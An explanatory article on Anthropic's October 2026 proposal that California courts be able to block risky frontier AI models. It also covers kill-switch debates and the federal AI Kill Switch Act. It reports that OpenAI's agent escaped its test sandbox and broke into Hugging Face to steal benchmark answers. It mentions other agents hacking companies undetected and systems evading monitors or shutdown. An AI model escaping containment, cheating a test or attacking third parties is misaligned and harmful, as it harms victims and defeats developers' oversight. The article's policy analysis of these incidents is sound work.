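# Anthropic's October 2026 proposal that California courts be able to block risky AI models

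## What did Anthropic tell Governor Newsom, and what led up to it?

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California with advice on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. Its most far-reaching recommendation was that, once a review had found that a model posed a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a court to block ..."

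The letter became public on 27 October, when Politico reported on it. A day later Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, wrote for Reuters that an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed the letter was authentic, and that Newsom's office had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, outlined the letter more fully on the technology site The Next Web, drawing partly on Politico. These accounts quote a few phrases of the letter, including Anthropic's words about the court, and paraphrase the rest.

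The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law defines them by the amount of computing power used to train them, and puts extra duties on large frontier developers, the companies above a certain revenue that train such models. "The government" would in practice be the attorney general, California's elected chief law officer, who already enforces the state's frontier AI law. To block a model, the attorney general would ask a judge for an injunction, a court order telling someone to do something or to stop doing it. The judge would decide whether to grant it, so no state agency would block a model on its own authority. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can punish it.

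According to Stanciuc, the process would start with independent evaluators reporting risks to the attorney general and end with the request to a judge. Anthropic also wanted outside safety auditors to work inside the leading AI companies, and it wanted large developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. It warned Newsom against relying too heavily on a kill switch, a built-in way to shut down an entire model in an emergency.

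### The agents that left their test environments

Newsom was collecting advice because of a series of incidents involving AI agents. An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, running code and using other software with little human direction.

The best-known incident came to light in July and involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. As Willison reconstructed it in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a model it had not yet released, with its guardrails turned off. Willison traces the test to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that academic researchers had built from real flaws in popular software, including the Linux kernel. An agent is supposed to pass a task by turning a reported flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's agent instead broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off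 computing environment meant to contain it. It then found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own. For those five days, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into a company but not who had built it. That gap is relevant to one of the questions Newsom later put to his agencies, which was what incidents AI companies should have to report to the state.

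Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to headlines that called the agent "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). In his view, the agent cheated at a task and did not rebel. The distinction probably matters less to regulators than to headline writers, since either way a developer failed to contain a system that attacked a third party. It matters more for Anthropic's later proposal that the model was unreleased. A state power that covered only the release of models would not have applied to it, and Politico reported that Anthropic wanted court orders to be able to cover a model's use inside the company too.

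In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, published by the nonprofit news site CalMatters, Kuang (2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, gained access to the open internet and attacked other companies and websites. Anthropic was therefore one of the two developers whose systems had alarmed the governor before it wrote the October letter, though that does not make its advice wrong.

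Public alarm peaked in September. Early that month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". According to Kuang, former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. President Donald Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

Congress had considered bills to restrict dangerous AI models but passed none. In July, House members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let US officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. In September, a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill to let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court. Lawmakers left for their pre-election break without advancing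 the bill, Rozen reported. The Trump administration had already intervened once, in June, when it cited national security in ordering Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models with strong hacking abilities. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. Press accounts don't show whether this experience influenced Anthropic's preference for having a judge decide.

### The executive order of 18 September

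Newsom responded on 18 September by signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In the preamble he cited agents that had worked, "in some instances undetected for months", to hack other companies, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The first danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, while the second is that a customer misuses a system that may be working as designed. Newsom added that federal action was not forthcoming and blamed the president and congressional leaders.

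A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but giving the attorney general a new ground for suing a company takes a statute. Most of the order therefore sets deadlines for officials, two of which concern laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. By 1 May 2027 the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's internal administration, must publish the application procedures and criteria for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that assess AI systems for safety under SB 813. By 1 December 2027 the agency must complete further tasks that correspond to AB 1405, the law creating a state registry of AI auditors.

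The third deadline is the one that drew Anthropic's letter. Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to send him recommendations for amending the state's AI safety laws. It was to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and develop the recommendations with national experts. He wanted to know whether each change was technically feasible and whether it would work, and he listed four that the agency had to consider "at least":

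- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organisations inside their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
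- widening the definition of the "critical safety incidents" that companies must report, so that it covers a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a system.

This was partly a reversal for Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Kuang notes that the kill switch was among the measures he was now reviving.

None of the four items mentions a court, an injunction or the attorney general. Anthropic's recommendations on auditors and kill switches answered questions Newsom had asked, but its recommendation on court orders went beyond his list, which the words "at least" had left open. Three of the four items would give the state better information about a model, and the other would ensure that a developer could turn a model off. The list did not cover who could make a company stop if an auditor found a serious danger and the company disagreed, or agreed but carried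 on anyway. Anthropic's recommendation on court orders filled that gap.

In the press release for the order, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom's office loosely described one proposal as "requiring independent third parties to write safety plans for frontier AI companies". In the order, Newsom asked only about outsiders verifying documents that the companies write themselves. Where the two differ, the signed order is the better guide to what the agencies had to do.

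Newsom named the expert advisers on 23 September, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). There were four:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years, later became the White House's first chief digital officer, and now sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity;
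- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI;
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford University who works on the governance of frontier science and technology and is a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

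Three of the four had held federal posts. Goldman said the order took on the hardest questions in the field, including who checks a lab's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down. The panel's role was to advise, and the Government Operations Agency remained formally responsible for the recommendations. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cases from outside the panel, Anthropic in its letter of 15 October and OpenAI in a list of recommendations sent on 20 October.

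### A governor with eleven weeks left

Anthropic sent its letter a month before the agency's deadline and less than twelve weeks before Newsom's term was due to end on 4 January 2027. The California constitution ends a governor's term on the Monday after 1 January following the election. Voters had not yet chosen Newsom's successor when Anthropic wrote.

The Legislature was not in session either. In even-numbered years, California's constitution bars both houses from passing most bills after 31 August, with narrow exceptions such as urgency measures, and Newsom signed his order more than two weeks after that deadline. In practice, he could either call a special session to give the attorney general a new power or leave the matter to the next governor.

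A California governor can call a special session by proclamation, and lawmakers may legislate only on the subjects the proclamation lists. Newsom raised the idea in an interview with Politico in the week he signed the order, and Kuang reported that the November recommendations could form the basis of such a session. Lawmakers would have had only seven weeks, from 16 November to 4 January, with Thanksgiving and Christmas in between, to turn the recommendations into bills, pass them in both houses and send them to Newsom.

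Newsom had not called a special session by late November. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, according to *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), an article on Focal News, a small local news site. He meant the leaders of the Legislature, who had not publicly committed themselves. Newsom could summon lawmakers without the leaders' consent, but he needed lawmakers' votes, and he said he wanted to do something that would produce a result. Focal News also mentioned his "widely expected" run for president in 2028, and said he faced some pressures to act before his term ended and others to leave the work to his successor. *Newsom*, a web page by the grassroots group AI Special Session, urges supporters to phone officials and ask for a session before he leaves office in January.

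Newsom would have almost no chance to sign a bill passed in the regular session. The newly elected Legislature convenes on 7 December, but in a regular session neither house may act on an ordinary bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of that house's members vote to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on the first day could not get a hearing until 7 January, three days after Newsom's term ends. The wait does not apply in a special session, so the choice of session largely determines which governor would sign the bill.

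By the start of December Newsom seemed to be preparing for the slower one. He said on 1 December that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could "hit the ground running" on AI laws that were still drafts, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. Four lawmakers had written bills based on recommendations his administration published in November, and he thought the bills could pass in the next few months. Unless lawmakers move much faster than that, Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, will decide whether to sign or veto them.

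## How would a court order blocking a model work?

Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator, the attorney general and a judge would all have to agree before California could block a model. The evaluator would report a danger, and the attorney general would decide whether it was serious and imminent enough to take to court. The judge could then order the company to pause the model. Stanciuc describes this sequence and, briefly, the auditors, funding and public reports that would support it.

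Anthropic had published similar ideas in more detail in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) mainly addressed the federal government but encouraged states to adapt the recommendations. Rozen notes that the October letter echoed the company's earlier proposals. The framework is therefore a reasonable guide to what Anthropic probably had in mind, but it doesn't prove what the company told Newsom.

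### From the evaluator to the judge

The evaluator would identify dangers and report them to an official who can act on them, but would have no power to stop anything itself. The state now depends heavily on the companies for this information. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. An evaluator could report a danger before it became an incident, and without the company's agreement.

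Stanciuc writes that the attorney general "could" then go to court, which suggests that the decision would be discretionary. An attorney general who doubted the evaluator's finding could presumably ask for more evidence, press the company for a voluntary pause, or do nothing. The office already has some means of checking for itself. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. A subpoena can force a company to hand over information, but it does not require the company to stop running the model.

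A judge would make the final decision on blocking a model. This is the main difference from the plan California published in November, under which state officials could themselves order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, as Johnson reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

Requiring three decisions protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it also makes it more likely that a real danger goes unblocked, because the evaluator, the attorney general and the judge must all recognise it. If each independently recognised four out of five real dangers, only about half of the dangers would lead to an order. In practice the share would probably be higher, because the attorney general and the judge would rely on the evaluator's findings. But a danger that the evaluator missed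 would usually not reach the other two.

### Serious risk and catastrophic harm

Public accounts of the letter give two different thresholds for going to court. Rozen and Stanciuc both quote a sentence in which Anthropic refers to a review that finds "a serious risk". According to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's report, the attorney general must see a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, which is much harder to show.

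A model that helps criminals empty a few thousand bank accounts poses a serious risk, but probably not a catastrophic one under California law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. (Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).) A model that could help a skilled team design a dangerous pathogen over three years does pose a catastrophic risk, but a judge might not consider that risk near-term.

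The two thresholds are compatible if they apply to different people. Evaluators might report every serious risk, and the attorney general might take only the gravest and most urgent ones to court. The quoted sentence may also have been a loose summary of the stricter test. Either way, lawmakers would have to word the threshold carefully, because the wording largely determines how often the state could use the power.

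Anthropic's other documents differ on whether the danger must be imminent. The June framework refers to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and doesn't require the harm to be close. The federal draft would require the risk to be both foreseeable and imminent. The reported wording of the letter seems to fall between the two.

### What an order could stop

Rozen describes the proposal as letting courts block the release of models. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that a judge could also stop a model's use inside the company or further work on it.

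An order against release would keep the model away from the public, including people who would misuse it. Timing matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because no order to the developer can recover copies that people have already downloaded. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, a judge can still order the developer to withdraw it after release.

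Internal use matters because developers use new models on their own code and experiments before the public can use them. An internal model may have weaker safeguards than the version customers get, and more access to the company's systems. It can also do harm outside the company without being released, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. Thieves could also steal a model that the company never meant to release.

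An order to stop work on a model would go further still, since it could halt a training run before the model gained a dangerous ability. It could also matter if the danger came from a developer using one model to help build a stronger one. In the June framework, Anthropic listed automated research and development among four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, because it could speed up the other three. Outsiders would find this danger hard to foresee. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, much of the best information on the automation of AI research stays inside the companies, and progress could accelerate with little warning.

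A court order blocking a model would need careful wording, because a ban on all further work would prevent the developer from retraining the model to remove the danger or testing new safeguards. A judge would probably want to exempt safety work, but the same experiment can often help make a model either safer or more dangerous. For example, an engineer who tests a model for hacking skills in order to block them also learns how to strengthen them.

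A ban on internal use would also be harder to enforce than a ban on release, because outsiders can't see whether a company's engineers have stopped using a model. The judge would need someone with access to the company to check, which is one reason the auditors matter to the rest of the proposal.

### Where the evidence would come from

Embedded auditors, who are outside safety auditors working inside each leading company, would have access to its models and tests. Stanciuc mentions both "independent evaluators" who report to the attorney general and "safety auditors" who work in-house. These may well be the same people, though Stanciuc doesn't say so.

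An auditor who visits once a year mostly examines what the company has prepared. An embedded auditor could look at unreleased models, read logs of agents' actions and ask engineers about an odd result on the day it appears. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants for similar reasons, though its inspectors are government employees and Anthropic's auditors would apparently come from outside organizations.

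The June framework gives some idea of the access that Anthropic considered adequate. Evaluators would get the developer's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report. They could put questions to the company and expect reasonable answers. They would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers outside review, including how to select external reviewers, when to bring them in and what access to give them. Anthropic can rewrite that policy whenever it likes, and has revised it several times this year, whereas a legal requirement would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

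There may not be enough good auditors. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Johnson described the profession as new and still struggling with conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing technology that can do almost anything. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged in the June framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

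The conflict of interest is mainly financial. An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it, especially when an unwelcome finding could lead to a court order against the company. In its letter, Anthropic proposed a state-run fund that companies would pay into instead of paying auditors directly. This is stricter than Anthropic's federal draft, which would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, as Hashim pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

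A fund solves only part of the problem. If companies could still choose their auditors, auditors would still compete to please them, even if the fund paid the fees. Anthropic called this "evaluator shopping" in the framework and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Neither Rozen nor Stanciuc reports whether the letter included anything similar. Such a provision would make a large difference to how far a judge could trust an auditor's evidence. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that, under the federal draft, the government's only view inside a company would probably come from an evaluator the company had picked.

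The other source of evidence would be the public risk reports due every six months. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish transparency reports before they deploy powerful new models, so the timing of those reports depends on when models are released. The six-monthly reports would be due even when a company had released nothing but had made large advances internally.

In the framework, Anthropic proposed that such a report cover every model the developer offers to customers, plus any "substantially riskier" model that it uses only internally. The developer would describe what its models can do in each of the four risk categories and how someone could use those abilities to cause harm. It would then explain its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. Companies could withhold trade secrets and dangerous details, but a reader of the public version should still be able to reach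 roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything.

These reports would be too infrequent to give timely warning. Noahpinion estimates that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, so they could more than double between reports. The reports would be more useful as a baseline. If a company had written in March that its models could not break into industrial control systems, and an auditor watched one do so in June, the attorney general could show a judge what had changed.

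### An illustration

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco has finished training a model and plans to release it in three weeks. Its engineers already use the model to run agents on the company's network. An embedded auditor tests the model on copies of the software that controls water treatment plants. In 9 of 40 attempts, the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about and takes over the software. The auditor then finds in the activity logs that one of the company's agents, working on an unrelated task, had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet a week earlier.

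On Monday the auditor shows the findings to the company. Its managers accept the test results but say they have closed the gap through which the agent escaped. They offer to add a filter before release but refuse to stop internal use, because half of their engineers depend on the model. On Tuesday the auditor sends the attorney general a report containing the test results, the logs and the company's reply.

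The attorney general's staff take two days to decide whether the case meets the threshold. The harm could clearly be catastrophic, since an attacker who controlled a treatment plant could poison a town. It is less clear whether the risk is near-term, because the release is still three weeks off and the repair may have worked. But an agent running on this model has already escaped once, and nobody outside the company has checked the repair. The attorney general concludes that the risk is near-term and asks for a voluntary pause. The company agrees only to delay the release by a week.

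On Friday the attorney general sues and asks for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. The state also asks the judge to keep the details of the attacks secret. The company's lawyers argue that the auditor ran the tests with some safeguards switched off and that a pause would cost tens of millions of dollars a week.

The judge forbids the release and any internal use except safety testing in a sealed-off environment. She declines to ban all further work, because the company needs to retrain the model to make it safer. She asks the auditor to report any breach. In two weeks she will hear arguments on a preliminary injunction, which would remain in force while the case continued.

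Only the order of the steps and the three things the judge could stop come from press accounts of the letter. The timetable, the auditor's meeting with managers, the secrecy, the exemption for safety work and the auditor's role in policing the order are assumptions. If the managers had agreed to a full pause on Monday, the case would probably never have reached a judge. Much of the power's effect might come from companies giving way early because they know the attorney general could sue.

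### What public accounts leave unspecified

Lawmakers who wanted to turn the proposal into a statute would have to settle several points on which Rozen and Stanciuc report nothing:

- How strong must the evidence be? If the state had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would almost never win, because the worst AI risks are mostly small chances of enormous harm. If it had to prove only that a material chance existed, it would win far more often. Under Anthropic's federal draft, according to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard" but not one so high that the government could never use the power.

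- How long would an order last? "Pause" suggests that it would be temporary, but a pause could run for two weeks or for the several years that a lawsuit can take. In the June framework, Anthropic suggested that emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

- How would a company get an order lifted? It might have to pass a new evaluation, or convince the judge that a particular safeguard worked. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the company must prove that the model has become safe or the state must prove that it is still dangerous.

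- Who would see the evidence? An auditor's report could contain trade secrets or amount to instructions for an attack, while California courts generally keep their records open to the public. In the framework, Anthropic wanted evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise to be largely free to publish their concerns.

- Which models would an order cover? A developer could retrain a blocked model slightly and give it a new name. An order that covered every descendant of the model would close that loophole, but it could also catch a successor that the developer had made safe.

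- Could the attorney general act without an evaluator's report, for example on a tip from an employee? One option in the framework would bar the government from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could go to court only over specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

- How quickly would an evaluator have to raise the alarm? The federal draft set a limit of 72 hours for imminent risks. In the hypothetical case above, an auditor who used all of that time would have reported on Thursday, and the attorney general would have gone to court the following week.

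## Why did Anthropic warn against relying on kill switches?

Newsom had asked his agencies to consider requiring a kill switch. Anthropic accepted that all the leading developers need a fast way to turn off their models, Stanciuc reports, but objected to a law that focused only on shutdowns. According to Rozen, the company wrote that requiring developers to build switches for entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It thought narrower steps would be more effective, such as disabling one problematic agent or cutting off one customer's access.

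Neither account makes clear whether Anthropic wanted the law to require a shutdown ability or only thought that companies should have one. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had left the same point open a month earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*, he told the BBC that most AI labs, including Anthropic, had ways to turn off their systems. He then asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party should be able to check it, and said society "might want to eventually pass rules around" that.

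### What it takes to shut down a model

The developer of a popular model loads copies of its weights onto servers in several data centres, and each copy answers requests separately. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "there's no single plug to pull." To shut the model down, engineers have to stop sending it requests and stop every server from running it. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, so shutting Claude down completely would involve them too.

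A developer can withdraw a model quickly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

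Shutting down a model doesn't undo what its agents have already done. An agent consists of a model and ordinary software that sends the model one request after another. If the model stops responding, the agent can't choose its next step, but its earlier actions remain in effect. An agent that was halfway through moving a company's payroll records to a new database may leave some records in the old database and some in the new one. If an agent has broken into another company's systems, the victim still has to find and repair the damage. Engineers therefore need good records of what each agent was doing, as well as a way to stop it.

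Customers may also depend on the model. The Miami Herald reported that in June they could still use Anthropic's other models, but some had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software before hackers did. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month. Technology leaders who asked the administration to lift the ban wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. A shutdown meant to reduce the danger of hacking can temporarily increase it. TechTarget advises companies to consider these interventions in their contracts with AI suppliers, even before any law requires a shutdown ability.

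Developers cannot control some copies of their models, such as downloaded weights and models in classified government systems. In April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its technology once deployed in classified settings. The government could presumably stop using such a model, but Anthropic could not shut it down remotely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation, which could in principle extend control to such copies. Axios notes that countries with access to the chips would need to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism.

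### Why a switch could reassure officials too much

A kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Newsom's executive order referred to agents that had hacked companies undetected for months, and a working switch would have made no difference during that time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI mainly lacked an alarm in July, since it could presumably have stopped its own test at any time.

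A shutdown also interrupts every customer, so managers will want strong evidence first and may wait too long for it. Cutting off one suspicious customer is far less disruptive, so a company can do it sooner and on weaker evidence, and can apologise if it was wrong. This is probably the best argument for the narrower steps that Anthropic prefers. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, already has a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account. Better controls of this kind would also have helped in June, because Anthropic's American customers could have kept both models if the company had been able to identify foreign users.

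Narrow steps work less well when the danger comes from the model itself. Every copy has the same weights, so a dangerous flaw in one copy is present in all of them. The June dispute was partly about such a flaw, after a tester found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. If Sacks was right, cutting off the tester would have helped little, because other users could have found the same jailbreak.

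Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer narrow steps, since it earns nothing from a model it has shut down. But in the same letter it proposed that judges be able to pause a whole model, including its use inside the company, so self-interest can't be the full explanation.

### The case for requiring one anyway

A company can't design a good shutdown procedure during an emergency. Its engineers need to know in advance which servers run the model and which customers, such as hospitals, need a warning. Someone with the authority to order a shutdown has to be reachable at any hour. The company also needs to practise the shutdown, because it may take six hours instead of the expected ten minutes.

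Clark's statement that most labs can already turn off their systems is some comfort, but a voluntary ability can decay without anyone outside noticing. A company that adds a data centre or a new cloud partner may forget to update the procedure. This is why Newsom asked about ongoing checks by an independent verification organisation as well as the switch itself. (The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.)

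Anthropic's own proposal depends on developers being able to stop their models. Courts generally don't hold a company in contempt for failing to do something impossible, so an injunction would do little against a developer that can't stop its model. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* likewise calls any legal power to halt a model "a declaration rather than a control" if the technical means to do it are missing.

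### The AI Kill Switch Act

The leading attempt at a federal mandate is a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu's office argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law required developers of powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene.

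The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop a model from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
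- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill covers more than shutting down whole models, despite its name. The power to suspend one account is very close to what Anthropic recommended to Newsom. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

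The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security order a company to use these abilities, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring mechanism, or otherwise escaping its developer's control.

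A company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users where possible. The department would check that it had complied. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

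The bill would let the secretary give an order only after an incident, though Lieu's office describes it as a way to stop AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". If testers found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the secretary would have no power to act until someone used it that way or the model misbehaved. Anthropic's proposal depends on a finding of risk, so a judge could block that model before its release.

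The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses, and OpenAI's agent was taking a test when it escaped. The department could argue that an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in a test. That seems the better reading, and the sponsors cite the attack as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute it. Lawmakers could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

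The powers in the bill would be useful even in ordinary cases, such as suspending a customer who is using a model for fraud, although a July op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), attributed the bill to science-fiction scenarios. In August, Lieu said in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that he wanted Congress to act before the end of the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

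### Are court orders an alternative to kill switches?

Court orders and kill switches mostly solve different problems. A court order settles who can make a company stop a model, while a kill switch determines whether the company is able to stop it. The year's disputes and incidents show that either can be missing. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic in June to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic was able to stop the model but disagreed that it needed to, so a better kill switch would have changed nothing. A judge could also order Anthropic to shut down its models in classified settings, but Anthropic would have no means of doing so.

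Even an emergency court order is likely to take hours or days, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. In the first hour, only the company can act, regardless of the law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the federal bill would also rely on the cooperation of private companies. Court orders are more useful for slower dangers, such as a planned release, and when a company doesn't want to stop.

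Precise controls would also let a judge restrict only the dangerous part of a model's use, such as one customer, one capability or one internal team. A judge who can only stop a model entirely or leave it alone may hesitate to act, especially if hospitals or security teams use it. The judge in the hypothetical case above banned internal use but allowed safety testing in a sealed-off environment, an order that would work only if the company could separate the two.

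Court orders and kill switches compete for lawmakers' attention. A kill switch is easy to explain to voters, and a legislature short of time might require one and put off deciding who can order its use until another year. Companies would then have a switch that no one could make them use, which is roughly the kind of false reassurance Anthropic described. OpenAI's recommendations to Newsom, which backed shutdown controls but not court orders, would lead to much the same result. A law that let judges order a model stopped without requiring companies to be able to stop it would be just as incomplete. Johnson reported that the state's November recommendations avoided the first gap by pairing a shutdown capability with an official power to order its use.

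## Had Anthropic asked for this kind of power before?

In June 2026, four months before it wrote to Newsom, Anthropic called for governments to be able to block dangerous models. Its earlier record mostly suggests that it opposed such power. In 2024 it lobbied to reduce California's power to act against AI companies before any harm occurred, although it was willing to accept an exception for imminent catastrophes. That exception looks a lot like what it requested in October 2026.

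### The letters on SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety and security protocols, and an early version would have let the state sue companies whose protocols fell short. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which here meant large penalties for inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong.

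Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. State officials, who had never built a frontier model, might get the rules wrong. The company instead wanted the state to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe. A developer whose poor safety protocol contributed to the disaster would share the liability, even if a terrorist misused the model. In theory, fear of that liability would make companies careful in advance.

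Liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Anthropic's detailed amendments partly allowed for this. Its summary limited pre-harm enforcement to honesty and transparency, but the amendments also kept enforcement for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". They did not specify what the state could do in such an emergency. Anthropic objected to one remedy in the bill, deleting a model's weights, because that could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create. It suggested that the developer delete all but a few copies and keep those under tight security.

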